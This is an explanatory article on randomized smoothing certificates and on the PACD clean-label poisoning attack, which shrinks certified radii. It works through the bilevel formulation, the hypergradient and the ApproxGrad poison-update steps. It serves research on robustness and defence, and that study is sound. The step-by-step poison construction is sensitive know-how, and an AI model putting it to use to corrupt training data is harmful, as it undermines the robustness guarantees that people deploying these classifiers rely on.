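# Data poisoning that reduces the certified radii of randomized smoothing

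## What does randomized smoothing guarantee, and where does the radius come from?

Randomized smoothing is a method for building image classifiers whose predictions come with a proof of stability. For each image, it gives a predicted class and a certified radius, and no change to the image smaller than that radius can change the prediction. Data poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker alters the training examples so that the trained network behaves as the attacker wants. *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?* (Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues, 2020) showed that imperceptible changes to correctly labelled training images can cut the average certified radius of a whole class of images by more than 30%, but the certificates computed afterwards are still mathematically correct.

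Randomized smoothing is a defence against adversarial examples. Given an image that a neural network classifies correctly, an attacker can usually find a perturbation too small for a person to notice that makes the network return a wrong class. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) recounts how researchers proposed many training methods that seemed to resist such attacks, and how others broke most of them with stronger attacks. The evidence for these empirical defences was only that the attacks tried so far had failed, whereas a certificate guarantees that no perturbation up to a stated size will change the prediction. When Cohen and colleagues wrote, smoothing was the only certified defence that anyone had made work on full-resolution ImageNet, the standard benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes.

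### From noisy copies to a radius

The construction starts from an ordinary trained network f, the base classifier. Take an image x, add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value, and run the noisy copy through f. Do this again with fresh noise, many times over. The base classifier will return one class for most copies and other classes for the rest. The smoothed classifier g returns the most frequent one:

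g(x) = the class c for which P(f(x + η) = c) is largest, with η drawn from N(0, σ²I).

Write p_A for the probability of that top class and p_B for the probability of the runner-up. The guarantee concerns g; the base classifier itself may remain as fragile as before. Lecuyer and colleagues had already proposed this construction as a provable defence, with a looser bound. Cohen and colleagues proved that g returns the same class for every perturbed image x + δ with ‖δ‖₂ < r, where

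r = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

The norm ‖δ‖₂ is the Euclidean length of the perturbation δ, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in colour values. With colour values scaled to run from 0 to 1, a perturbation of length 1.0 could change one colour value by the full 255 levels, or 1,000 colour values by about 8 levels each.

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. It converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. It rises slowly around 0.5 and steeply near 1, so when nearly all the noisy copies already agree, another fraction of a percent of agreement increases the radius a lot.

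In practice most people use a simpler formula. The runner-up can have at most the probability that the top class leaves over, so p_B ≤ 1 − p_A, and putting 1 − p_A in its place gives

r = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

The short formula never gives a larger radius than the full, two-class formula, and it gives a radius only when p_A exceeds one half. With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.7 and p_B = 0.1, the full formula gives a radius of 0.23 and the short one gives 0.13. The two nearly coincide when p_A is close to 1. Under the short formula, the radii at σ = 0.25 are as follows.

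| p_A | Certified radius at σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.06 |
| 0.80 | 0.21 |
| 0.90 | 0.32 |
| 0.99 | 0.58 |
| 0.999 | 0.77 |

The short formula comes from a worst-case argument. The noisy copies of x form a Gaussian cloud centred on x, and the noisy copies of x + δ form the same cloud shifted by δ. We know only that f assigns class A to a share p_A of the original cloud, so the certificate must hold for every such f. The worst case is the f that assigns A to as little of the shifted cloud as possible. By the same reasoning as the Neyman–Pearson lemma in statistics, this f assigns A to the points where the shifted cloud is least dense relative to the original. For two Gaussians of equal width, this relative density depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ, so the boundary of class A is flat and perpendicular to δ. The boundary is Φ⁻¹(p_A) standard deviations from the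 centre of the original cloud, and the shift moves the centre ‖δ‖₂/σ standard deviations closer to it. Class A therefore keeps a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ) of the shifted cloud, which is above one half exactly when ‖δ‖₂ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) derived the same bound differently in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*. As the image moves, Φ⁻¹ of a class's probability changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance. If this value starts at Φ⁻¹(p_A), the image must move at least σΦ⁻¹(p_A) before it falls to zero.

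Neither proof uses anything about f beyond its class probabilities at x, so the network can have any architecture and size, which is why smoothing scales where other methods do not. The bound is also tight in the sense that p_A and p_B alone cannot certify a larger radius. For any perturbation longer than r, there is some base classifier with the same p_A and p_B whose smoothed version would change its answer. A real network is rarely that worst case, and its smoothed predictions often hold well past r. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) certifies part of this extra distance by also assuming a limit on how quickly the network's outputs can change.

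### Estimating p_A by sampling

No one can compute p_A exactly for a deep network, so the certificate uses an estimate. In their experiments, Cohen and colleagues first run the base classifier on 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the most common class. They then run it on 100,000 new copies and count how often it returns that class. Reusing the first 100 would bias the count upwards, because the guessed class may have been the most common there by chance.

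The procedure uses the count to compute a lower confidence bound on p_A with the Clopper-Pearson method for binomial proportions. The true p_A lies below this bound with probability at most α, which is set to 0.001. If the bound is above one half, the procedure returns the class and a radius of σ times Φ⁻¹ of the bound. Otherwise it abstains, returning no prediction, because it could not establish a certificate. Suppose 99,000 of 100,000 copies agree. The lower bound is then about 0.989, and at σ = 0.25 the radius is about 0.57, compared with 0.58 if p_A were known to be exactly 0.99. At this sample size, having to estimate p_A reduces the radius only slightly in the middle of the range.

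The probability α is the chance that a batch of noisy copies produces a radius larger than the formula would give for the true p_A. It covers only the randomness of the noise draws.

Sampling also explains why the short formula is popular, since it needs a confidence bound for only one class. Using p_B as well requires bounds that hold for several classes at once, and Delattre and colleagues point out that the standard correction divides α by the number of classes. On ImageNet, each class gets a thousandth of α, which widens every interval. They also give a counterexample to earlier work that divided α by two. Their method groups the unlikely classes together so that fewer bounds are needed.

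The number of samples limits the radius that can be certified. If all n copies return the same class, which is the best case, the tightest available lower bound on p_A is α^(1/n). With α = 0.001 and n = 100,000, this bound is about 0.99993, and Φ⁻¹ of it is about 3.81. Hence r cannot exceed about 0.95 at σ = 0.25, even for a network that returns the right class on every noisy image. The maximum is about 1.91 at σ = 0.5 and about 3.81 at σ = 1.0. More sampling helps very little. At σ = 0.25, a million copies would raise the maximum only to about 1.09, while 10,000 copies, a common choice in recent papers to save computation, lower it to about 0.80. Plots of certified accuracy against radius therefore fall abruptly to zero at these maximum values.

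Cohen and colleagues took 15 seconds to certify one image from CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes, and 110 seconds to certify one from ImageNet. *RRISE* (2026) gives a figure of more than 1,500 GPU-hours for certifying the 50,000 ImageNet images. Predicting a class without a radius takes far less computation, since a hundred noisy copies of the image are often enough.

### Training a base classifier that tolerates noise

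The theorem holds for any base classifier, but for most of them it gives no useful guarantee, because the noise is much larger than the perturbations it protects against. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so Gaussian noise with σ = 0.25 moves it a distance of about 14, while the certified radius is at most 0.95. A network trained only on clean images has never received inputs this noisy, so its p_A will be low or its top class will be wrong. The radius therefore depends almost entirely on how the base classifier was trained to handle noise. Mehra and colleagues attack three such training methods.

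Gaussian augmentation is the simplest way to train a network for randomized smoothing. At each step, the training program adds fresh noise from N(0, σ²I) to the training image and minimizes the usual cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct label. Cohen and colleagues trained this way, with the same σ they used for certification.

SmoothAdv, the method of Salman and colleagues, adds adversarial training. For each training image x, it searches a small ℓ2 ball for the point x′ that most damages the smoothed classifier, where the average probability of the correct class over noisy copies is lowest. The network then trains on noisy copies of x′. The search has to average the probabilities before taking the logarithm, because averaging the losses of the individual copies amounts to attacking the base classifier, and Cohen and colleagues had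 found such attacks ineffective against the smoothed one. Ordinary adversarial training of the base classifier also gave noticeably smaller certified figures. SmoothAdv is a heuristic, so the proof still comes from applying the same certification procedure as before to the trained network, which has higher values of p_A.

MACER, which Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *MACER*, introduced, drops the attack and puts the radius into the loss. A count of votes has no useful gradient, so the method averages the network's output probabilities over k noisy copies (16 on CIFAR-10) and computes a "soft" radius from the averages. Writing ẑ for the averaged probability of the correct class y and ξ for Φ⁻¹(ẑ) minus Φ⁻¹ of the runner-up's average, the loss on one image is

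−log ẑ + (λσ/2) · max(γ − ξ, 0),

with the radius term active only when the smoothed classifier already gets the image right. The number λ sets the weight of robustness against accuracy. The cap γ stops the optimizer from pushing further once the margin is large enough, which is necessary because Φ⁻¹ becomes so steep near 1 that its gradients would otherwise explode.

Zhai and colleagues compared the three on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, using the same 110-layer network. Their comparison uses two measures that recur throughout this subject. The certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test images that the procedure classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least r. At r = 0, this is the share classified correctly with any positive radius. (Papers often write "approximate certified accuracy", because sampling leaves a small chance of error in each certificate.) The average certified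 radius, or ACR, is the mean certified radius over all test images, counting misclassifications and abstentions as zero. It equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius.

| Training method | ACR | Certified accuracy at r = 0 | at 0.25 | at 0.5 | at 0.75 | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian augmentation | 0.416 | 75% | 60% | 43% | 26% | 1.3 |
| SmoothAdv | 0.538 | 74% | 67% | 57% | 47% | 82.9 |
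| MACER | 0.556 | 81% | 71% | 59% | 43% | 61.6 |

Gaussian augmentation and SmoothAdv classify almost the same share of images correctly, but their average certified radius (ACR) differs by nearly 30%. Training choices can evidently change the radii substantially with little effect on accuracy. Accuracy and ACR can even move in opposite directions. At σ = 0.5, SmoothAdv has lower accuracy at radius 0 than Gaussian augmentation (50% against 65%) but a much higher ACR (0.709 against 0.491), which is one reason to read ACR together with accuracy.

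### What smoothing certifies today

In 2019, Cohen and colleagues' best ImageNet classifiers had a certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5 and 37% at radius 1.0. Much of the progress since then has come from placing a denoiser in front of the classifier. A diffusion model pretrained to generate images removes most of the noise from each copy, and an ordinary strong classifier labels the result. The denoiser and classifier together act as the base classifier, so the theorem applies unchanged.

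*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) measures such a system with off-the-shelf parts and 10,000 noise samples per image. On ImageNet at σ = 0.5, it certified 64.4% of images at radius 0.5 and 52.4% at radius 1.0. On CIFAR-10, the best figures were 57.0% at radius 0.5, with σ = 0.25, and 28.6% at radius 1.0, with σ = 0.5. No single σ works best at both small and large radii. A larger σ increases the radius for a given p_A, but the added noise hides more of the image and lowers p_A. As σ rose from 0.25 to 1.0, the certified accuracy at radius 0 on CIFAR-10 fell from 86.6% to 48.0%. Sun and colleagues therefore let a second smoothed network choose σ for each image. After fine-tuning, their system reached 45.3% on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5 and 60.6% on ImageNet. This compromise across radii gives up some accuracy at the radii where a fixed σ does best.

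Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) report higher certified accuracy in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, where they train the classifier on the images that the denoiser restores worst. They report 62.8% at radius 0.5 and 46.6% at radius 1.0 on CIFAR-10, and 74% and 64% at the same radii on ImageNet. But they certified only 100 ImageNet images, so those two percentages have a sampling error of roughly nine points either way, compared with about four points for the 500 CIFAR-10 images. Salman and colleagues had already reached 63% at radius 0.5 on CIFAR-10 in 2019, using extra data, so the clear gains on that dataset are at larger radii.

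*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (Dhar, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses a somewhat different method. Its network has a built-in limit on how fast its outputs can change, and the radius is derived from the gap between the two highest outputs. The paper reports 70.1% at radius 0.25 and 56.7% at radius 0.5 on CIFAR-10. Its method also allows it to report certified images at radius 2.0 with σ = 0.25, far beyond what Gaussian smoothing alone allows. Its ImageNet comparison needs checking, because it lists plain smoothing at σ = 0.25 as achieving 48.7% at radius 0.25 and zero at radius 0.5, whereas Cohen and colleagues had measured 49% at radius 0.5.

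At radius 0.5, current systems seem to certify about 60% of CIFAR-10 images and perhaps two thirds of ImageNet images. These perturbations are small, so there is little certified radius to lose. A change of length 0.5, spread evenly over a 224-by-224-pixel ImageNet image, alters each colour value by about a third of one level out of 255. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) also reports that smoothing still certifies only against small attacks and lowers accuracy on ordinary images in return.

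### Where the training data enters

The experiments described so far all used clean training data. In data poisoning, an attacker changes some of the images before training, but does not need to touch the network or the images it will later classify. Mehra and colleagues note that an attacker could get access because people who build large training sets scrape images from the web, where anyone can post them, or crowdsource them from strangers.

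In clean-label poisoning, the attacker alters the training images slightly and leaves their correct labels in place. A poisoned picture of a ship still looks like a ship and is labelled "ship", so a person who checks the labels finds nothing wrong. Mehra and colleagues limit the alteration with a poison budget ε in the ℓ∞ norm, so no colour value in a poisoned training image may differ from the original by more than ε. The certified radius r instead bounds the total length of a change to one test image.

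The smoothing theorem covers only changes to the test input. It takes p_A as given and holds for any base classifier, however it was trained. But p_A is the probability that a particular trained network returns the top class on a noisy copy of the input, and the network's weights depend on its training data. An attacker who can alter that data can therefore change p_A, and with it the radius, without changing the formula, the sampling procedure or the test image.

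## How can altered training data shrink a radius without changing the predicted label?

Suppose a base classifier returns "ship" for 99% of the noisy copies of a test image when trained on clean data, but for only 76% when trained on poisoned data. The smoothed classifier labels the image "ship" in both cases, because its label depends only on which class gets the most votes. But the certified radius, σΦ⁻¹(p_A), depends on the size of the majority, so at σ = 0.25 it falls from about 0.58 to about 0.18, a loss of nearly 70%.

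Because Φ⁻¹ is steep near 1, a small fall in p_A shrinks the radius most where p_A is highest. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 adds as much radius as raising it from 0 to 0.76. The images that the network classifies most consistently under noise therefore have the most radius to lose, and their labels are the hardest to flip. An attack that lowers p_A by a few percentage points for these images reduces the ACR but hardly affects accuracy.

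Sun and colleagues also give an artificial example in which the less accurate classifier has the higher ACR. There are two equally common classes. One classifier returns the same class for every input with p_A = 1, so it is right half the time. Another is right on every input, with p_A = 0.9. With σ = 1 and 50 noise samples per input, the first has an ACR of 0.565 and the second 0.544. With the usual 100,000 samples, the ACRs are roughly 1.9 and 1.3.

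When there are more than two classes, an image can also lose its certificate but keep its label. Suppose that poisoning lowers p_A to 0.45 and the runner-up has 0.20. The correct class still wins, but the standard procedure abstains, so the image counts as a failure in certified accuracy at radius 0. Delattre and colleagues point out that the full, two-class formula can still certify such an image. In this example, with σ = 0.25, the radius would be about 0.09. Certified accuracy at radius 0 can therefore fall even if the smoothed classifier labels just as many images correctly.

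### The linear case

This arithmetic shows how a lower p_A affects the radius, but not whether small changes to correctly labelled training data can lower p_A. Mehra and colleagues prove that they can in a very simple setting, a linear classifier that separates two classes of points on a line.

Cohen and colleagues proved that smoothing a two-class linear classifier, in any number of dimensions, leaves its predictions unchanged and gives a certified radius equal to the input's distance from the boundary. The predictions stay the same because a Gaussian centred on one side of a flat boundary has more than half its mass on that side. If the input is a distance d from the boundary, the share of noisy copies that stay on its side is p_A = Φ(d/σ), so the certified radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A) is exactly d for any σ. This is the true distance to the nearest input with the other label, so when the boundary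 moves, the radius changes by as much as that distance does.

The training set has n points x⁻ᵢ from the negative class and n points x⁺ᵢ from the positive class, and the negatives have the smaller mean. The attacker targets the negative class and can replace each x⁻ᵢ with a poisoned value uᵢ that differs from it by at most ε, without changing any labels. The victim then fits a line wx + b to the labels −1 and +1 by least squares, and predicts the sign of wx + b. The attacker chooses the uᵢ to minimize the ACR of negative test points under the resulting classifier. This is a bilevel optimization problem because the attacker's objective depends on the solution to the victim's least-squares problem.

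For least squares, the inner problem has an exact solution. A fitted line always passes through the point given by the mean of the inputs and the mean of the labels. With equal numbers of −1 and +1 the mean label is zero, so the line crosses zero at the mean of all the training inputs. The decision threshold is therefore

t = −b/w = (Σuᵢ + Σx⁺ᵢ)/2n.

The slope w has the same sign as Σx⁺ᵢ − Σuᵢ. If the poisoned negatives have a smaller mean than the positives, w is positive and the classifier labels everything below t as negative. A negative test point at x < t has certified radius t − x. A negative test point above t is misclassified, so its radius counts as zero.

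Theorem 1 of the paper gives the attacker's best choice. G is the gap between the two class means before poisoning, (Σx⁺ᵢ − Σx⁻ᵢ)/n.

- If ε < G, there is a unique best attack, uᵢ = x⁻ᵢ − ε for every i.
- If ε ≥ G, there are two locally optimal attacks, uᵢ = x⁻ᵢ − ε and uᵢ = x⁻ᵢ + ε.

The proof starts from how far the threshold can move. Half of the training points are poisoned, each by at most ε, so their overall mean, which is t, can move by at most ε/2 in either direction. The ACR of the negative class as a function of t is

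f(t) = ∫ (t − x) P₋(x) dx, taken over x from −∞ to t,

where P₋ is the density of negative test points. Its derivative is the share of negative test points below t, which is the share that the classifier gets right. A share cannot be negative, so f never decreases as t rises, and the attacker wants t as low as possible. He gets the lowest t by moving every negative training point down by the full ε. He does not need to know the test distribution, since the argument holds for any P₋.

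The attacker moves the negative training points away from the positive class, which makes the two training classes easier to separate. The threshold shifts in the same direction, but the negative test points stay where they were, so the threshold ends up closer to them.

The other local optimum requires a budget large enough to move the mean of the negatives past that of the positives. The slope w then changes sign, and the classifier labels everything above t as negative. The radius of a correctly classified negative point becomes x − t, so the attacker moves his points up by ε to make t as high as possible. This would ruin the classifier's accuracy on well-separated classes, so the smaller-budget case is the relevant one for an attacker who wants to reduce radii while leaving most predicted labels unchanged.

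The formula for f implies that a negative test point below both the old and new thresholds keeps its label but loses exactly ε/2 of its radius. Only points in the strip of width ε/2 between the two thresholds change label. So accuracy changes little when few test points lie in that strip, and the ACR of the negative class falls by at most ε/2.

Corollary 2 covers an attacker who can alter only part of the negative class. Poisoning a fraction q of the negative training points, each by up to ε̃, has the same effect as poisoning all of them by up to qε̃, because t depends only on the sum of the uᵢ. An attacker who controls a tenth of the class needs ten times the budget per point to do the same damage as one who controls all of it. The formal statement in the proof assumes a budget at least as large as the gap between the class means, but the calculation for the downward attack does not need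 that assumption.

### A worked example

In this example, the negative training points are at 0.0 and 0.2, and the positive ones are at 0.8 and 1.0. The threshold is the mean of all four, 0.5. With ε = 0.2, well under the gap of 0.8 between the class means, the best attack moves the negative points to −0.2 and 0.0, which lowers the threshold to 0.4. The table lists four negative test points and the share of their noisy copies that the classifier labels negative at σ = 0.25.

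| Test point | Radius before | Radius after | Share labelled negative before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| 0.45 | 0.05 | 0 (misclassified) | 0.58 | 0.42 |

The point at 0.10 loses a quarter of its radius and keeps its label. The point at 0.45 was already close to the threshold and now crosses it, so it is misclassified. Someone checking accuracy would notice the attack only if enough test points are between 0.4 and 0.5.

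The victim's training results would not raise suspicion either. The poisoned classes are further apart, so the fitted line's sum of squared errors on its training set falls from 0.24 to 0.15. We can also check Corollary 2 by letting the attacker move only the point at 0.0, by up to 0.4. Moving it to −0.4 makes the training inputs −0.4, 0.2, 0.8 and 1.0, and their mean is again 0.4.

The attack increases the radii of positive test points by as much as it reduces those of negative ones. For example, a positive test point at 0.9 had a radius of 0.4 and now has 0.5. If both classes are equally common and all their test points are far from the threshold, the ACR over the whole test set does not change, and the attack is visible only in the figures for the targeted class.

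### A check with two Gaussian clouds

Mehra and colleagues also compared their numerical attack with a problem they could solve by hand. They drew two-dimensional points from two round Gaussian distributions centred at (0.2, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.8), each with standard deviation 0.3. The best boundary is the line halfway between the centres, 0.4243 from each. The attacker may change each coordinate of the first class by up to ε = 0.1. Moving the whole class diagonally away from the other puts its training centre at (0.1, 0.1) and moves the boundary half as far in the same direction, by ε/√2, or 0.0707. The radius at the original centre should then be 0.3536. The paper prints 0.3546, apparently by mistake.

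They then ran the attack numerically against logistic regression trained with Gaussian augmentation, with these results for the targeted class.

| σ | ACR, clean | ACR, poisoned | Certified accuracy at r = 0, clean | Poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.4047 | 0.3585 | 90.0% | 88.0% |
| 0.50 | 0.4139 | 0.3587 | 90.0% | 87.6% |
| 0.75 | 0.4123 | 0.3544 | 90.0% | 87.6% |

Mehra and colleagues conclude that the numerical solution matches the analytic one. The poisoned values are within about 0.005 of 0.3536, but the clean values are below 0.4243, so the measured falls of 0.046 to 0.058 are smaller than the predicted 0.071. The comparison is also slightly inexact because 0.4243 is the radius at the centre of the class, not an average over it. For the ideal boundary, the ACR is about 0.435 before poisoning and 0.371 after, a fall of 15%, and accuracy on the class should drop from 92% to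 88%. The measured ACR fell by 11% to 14%, so the attack achieved most of the possible reduction. Changing σ made little difference, as the theory predicts for a linear classifier.

A change too small to see in any one pixel can be large compared with a certified radius, because the poison budget ε applies to each coordinate separately. In d dimensions, it allows a shift of length up to ε√d, and the decision boundary can move by up to half that length. For CIFAR-10, where d = 3,072, and the budget of 0.03 that Mehra and colleagues used, the boundary could move by at most about 0.83, which is close to the largest radius that sampling can certify at σ = 0.25. A linear classifier would reach this limit only if the two class means differed by the same amount in every colour value, which is not true of photographs.

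### What carries over to deep networks

Training a network has no exact solution like the formula for t, and Mehra and colleagues call direct analysis of non-linear models intractable. For networks, they search for poisons numerically, using an attack that approximates how training would respond to each change. The search is not guaranteed to find the best attack. The damage also need not be proportional to ε, and poisoning a tenth of a class need not require ten times the budget.

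The theory of poisoning is narrow even for linear models. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) studies attacks on overall accuracy, and it characterizes the best attack exactly only for one-dimensional data drawn from a mixture of two Gaussians. It proves that the attacker never needs a poison distribution with more than two distinct points. Its main theorem assumes that the classes are equally common and have equal variances, and it leaves an unrestricted weight w to future work.

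A smaller radius also means something different for a network. On the line, p_A and the distance to the boundary determine each other, so a certificate shrinks only if the boundary has moved closer. For a network, the certified radius is only a lower bound on that distance. Poisoning could lower p_A by scattering small regions of the wrong class through the noise cloud, with much less effect on how far an attacker must move the image to change the smoothed prediction. Cohen and colleagues knew that their exact result for linear classifiers need not hold for networks, so they tested the bound by attacking a smoothed ImageNet classifier at distances beyond the certified radius. Mehra and colleagues likewise measured how far test images were from the decision boundaries of their poisoned networks, because no theorem gives that distance.

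## How does the bilevel attack compute its poisons?

Poisons built for ordinary training hardly affect networks that train on noisy images, so an attack on a smoothed classifier has to anticipate the victim's training method. Mehra and colleagues showed this before presenting their own attack. They altered every training image of one class so that a network trained without noise would misclassify that class. The target was "ship" in CIFAR-10 and the digit 8 in MNIST, a set of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits. They then trained five networks from scratch with each training method, using σ = 0.25 for the three robust methods. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the base classifiers' accuracy on the target class.

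| Dataset | Training method | Clean data | Poisoned data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Standard | 99.28% ± 0.01 | 60.08% ± 12.6 |
| MNIST | Gaussian augmentation | 98.99% ± 0.14 | 98.31% ± 1.65 |
| MNIST | SmoothAdv | 99.18% ± 0.23 | 99.31% ± 0.29 |
| MNIST | MACER | 99.21% ± 0.56 | 98.31% ± 0.58 |
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 92.71% ± 1.31 | 0.36% ± 0.37 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian augmentation | 88.84% ± 2.39 | 88.38% ± 2.13 |
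| CIFAR-10 | SmoothAdv | 79.48% ± 2.69 | 74.95% ± 3.45 |
| CIFAR-10 | MACER | 87.12% ± 1.17 | 88.54% ± 4.52 |

On CIFAR-10, the standard networks misclassified almost every ship, while those trained with Gaussian augmentation lost half a percentage point of accuracy. The largest drop among the robust methods was 4.5 points, for SmoothAdv, which is not much more than the spread between the five networks. These figures measure only accuracy, so they don't show whether the same poisons reduced the certified radii. But they do show that an attacker cannot count on poisons made for one kind of training to work against another.

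### Two nested problems

Mehra and colleagues call their attack Poisoning Against Certified Defenses, or PACD. It searches for poisoned images u₁, …, uₙ that solve the following bilevel problem:

minimize R(D_val; θ*(u)) over u, with ‖uᵢ − xᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε for every i,

where θ*(u) is the θ that minimizes L_robust(D_clean ∪ D_poison; θ).

The second line is the inner problem, which the victim solves. L_robust is the loss of a robust training method, and θ denotes the network's weights. The victim trains on both D_poison and D_clean. D_poison contains the altered images uᵢ with the labels of the originals xᵢ, and D_clean is the part of the training set that the attacker cannot change.

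The first line is the attacker's outer problem. R is the ACR on D_val, about 500 images of the target class that the attacker keeps out of training. They stand in for the test images the victim will later certify, which the attacker has not seen.

Bilevel poisoning predates PACD, and the survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) dates its first use on neural networks to 2017. Earlier attacks targeted accuracy. For PACD, Mehra and colleagues instead put a certified radius in the outer problem and robust training in the inner one. Other certification procedures would fit the same outer problem if their radius is differentiable.

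PACD's objective does not require the poisoned network to classify images correctly. A misclassified image counts as having a radius of zero, which is the best result the attacker can get for that image. How much accuracy the network keeps therefore has to be measured by experiment.

### Why the attack uses a soft radius

To improve the poisons by gradient descent, the attacker needs the gradient of R with respect to the weights. The certification procedure doesn't provide a usable gradient, because it estimates p_A by counting votes. A tiny change in the weights usually doesn't change the predicted class of any noisy copy, so the count stays the same and its gradient is zero. Zhai and colleagues point out that the exact p_A varies smoothly with the weights, so only the sampled estimate has this problem.

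PACD therefore uses MACER's soft radius, which averages output probabilities instead of counting votes. To keep this average close to the share of votes, the attack multiplies the network's raw outputs by 16 before converting them into probabilities. For example, if there were only two classes and their raw outputs differed by 0.2, the probabilities would be 0.55 and 0.45 without the multiplication, and 0.96 and 0.04 with it. As the multiplier grows, the soft radius converges to the ordinary one.

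For MNIST, the attack averages over 20 noisy copies of each held-out image, while certification uses 100,000. The attack's estimate can be rough because it only guides the search. Mehra and colleagues measure the damage afterwards with the standard certification procedure.

Held-out images that the soft classifier already gets wrong contribute nothing to the gradient. Among the others, the most confidently classified images have the most influence, because Φ⁻¹ is about 13 times as steep at 0.99 as at 0.7.

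### The hypergradient

Write ξ(θ) for the soft ACR on the held-out images and ζ(u, θ) for the victim's training loss. Changing a pixel in a training image has no direct effect on ξ. It changes the weights that training arrives at, and those weights change ξ. By the chain rule,

dξ/du = (dθ*/du)ᵀ ∇_θ ξ.

Backpropagation can compute the last factor, which is an ordinary gradient. The other factor, dθ*/du, describes how the final weights respond to each training pixel. The weights θ* have no formula, but the implicit function theorem gives their derivative.

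At a minimum of the training loss, the gradient with respect to the weights is zero, so ∇_θ ζ(u, θ*(u)) = 0. If the attacker changes u slightly and the victim trains to the new minimum, this gradient must be zero again. Its total derivative with respect to u is therefore zero as well:

∇²_θu ζ + H · dθ*/du = 0.

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the weights. The matrix ∇²_θu ζ holds the mixed derivatives, which measure how much each pixel affects the training gradient of each weight. Solving for dθ*/du and substituting it into the chain rule gives

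dξ/du = −(∇²_θu ζ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇_θ ξ.

This is the hypergradient, the gradient of the outer objective with the effect of retraining included.

The formula is easy to check when the model is a single number θ. Suppose the victim fits θ to two data points, u and c, by minimizing ½(θ − u)² + ½(θ − c)². The second derivative with respect to θ is 2 and the mixed derivative is −1, so the formula gives dθ*/du = 1/2. This is correct, because the best θ is the mean, (u + c)/2.

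The derivation assumes that the inner problem has a single solution for each u and that H is invertible, as Mehra and Hamm (2019) state in *Penalty Method for Inversion-Free Deep Bilevel Optimization*. They acknowledge that the solution may not be unique in practice. It is not unique for deep networks, which can fit the same data with many different weights.

### Computing it without inverting the Hessian

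The attack on CIFAR-10 uses ResNet-20, a network with about 270,000 weights. Its Hessian would have more than 70 billion entries, far too many to invert. Mehra and colleagues use an algorithm called ApproxGrad, which follows earlier work including that of Pedregosa (2016), in *Hyperparameter optimization with approximate gradient*. Pedregosa wanted to tune settings such as the strength of regularization, which is also a bilevel problem. In PACD, each round of ApproxGrad has four steps:

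1. Train the network for ten updates on a batch of clean and poisoned images.
2. Look for a vector q that satisfies Hq = ∇_θ ξ, using ten updates that reduce the difference between the two sides.
3. Compute the approximate hypergradient p = −(∇²_θu ζ)ᵀ q.
4. Replace u by u − 0.1p, then clip every colour value to within ε of its original value.

Clipping is the projection that keeps the poisons inside the budget. The second step solves the linear system for q, which equals H⁻¹∇_θ ξ, the vector that appears in the hypergradient, so the attack doesn't have to invert H. Solving the system requires only the product Hq, which is the rate at which the training gradient changes as the weights move in the direction q. Automatic differentiation can compute this product without storing H.

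Mehra and Hamm compare ApproxGrad's running time and memory use with those of differentiating through the training updates. Differentiating backwards requires storing the weights from every update, and differentiating forwards multiplies the running time by the number of poisoned pixel values. ApproxGrad's running time grows in proportion to the number of updates, while its memory use stays constant.

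The hypergradient in each round is approximate, because ten updates do not train the network to a minimum or solve the linear system exactly. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024) describes the same two approximations in the general method. Pedregosa proved that such a search still converges to a stationary point, where no small permitted change improves the objective to first order, if the errors shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite. He also assumed smooth loss functions, an invertible Hessian at the inner solutions, and a convex, bounded set of permitted values. The poison budget meets the last condition, but running ten updates in every round does not guarantee that the errors shrink, and a deep network may not meet the other conditions. The theorem therefore does not cover PACD, and the evidence that its poisons work is the damage they do when a victim trains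 on them.

A better solver might find more damaging poisons, so the damage that PACD achieves is best read as a minimum for an attacker with this much access. Mehra and Hamm tested ApproxGrad on small problems where the Hessian was singular or nearly so, and it did not reach the solution even with added regularization. Their own method did reach it. Instead of requiring that training has converged, their method penalizes the size of the training gradient. They also used both methods to learn how much weight to give each image when training a CIFAR-10 classifier with half the labels corrupted. The classifier reached 68.1% accuracy with ApproxGrad and 79.0% with the penalty method. The two methods performed about equally well in an accuracy-poisoning test without a limit on the perturbation.

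### Restarting the network

Each round trains the network only briefly, but its weights carry over to the next round, so the training accumulates. But the hypergradient then describes how one particular set of weights would respond to the poisons. The victim will start from different random weights and probably reach a different minimum, where the same poisons may have little effect.

Mehra and colleagues therefore reinitialize the network after every few updates of the poisons, so that the poisons are optimized against a series of different networks instead of just one. They report that this helped the poisons in their experiments remain effective when the victim trained from scratch.

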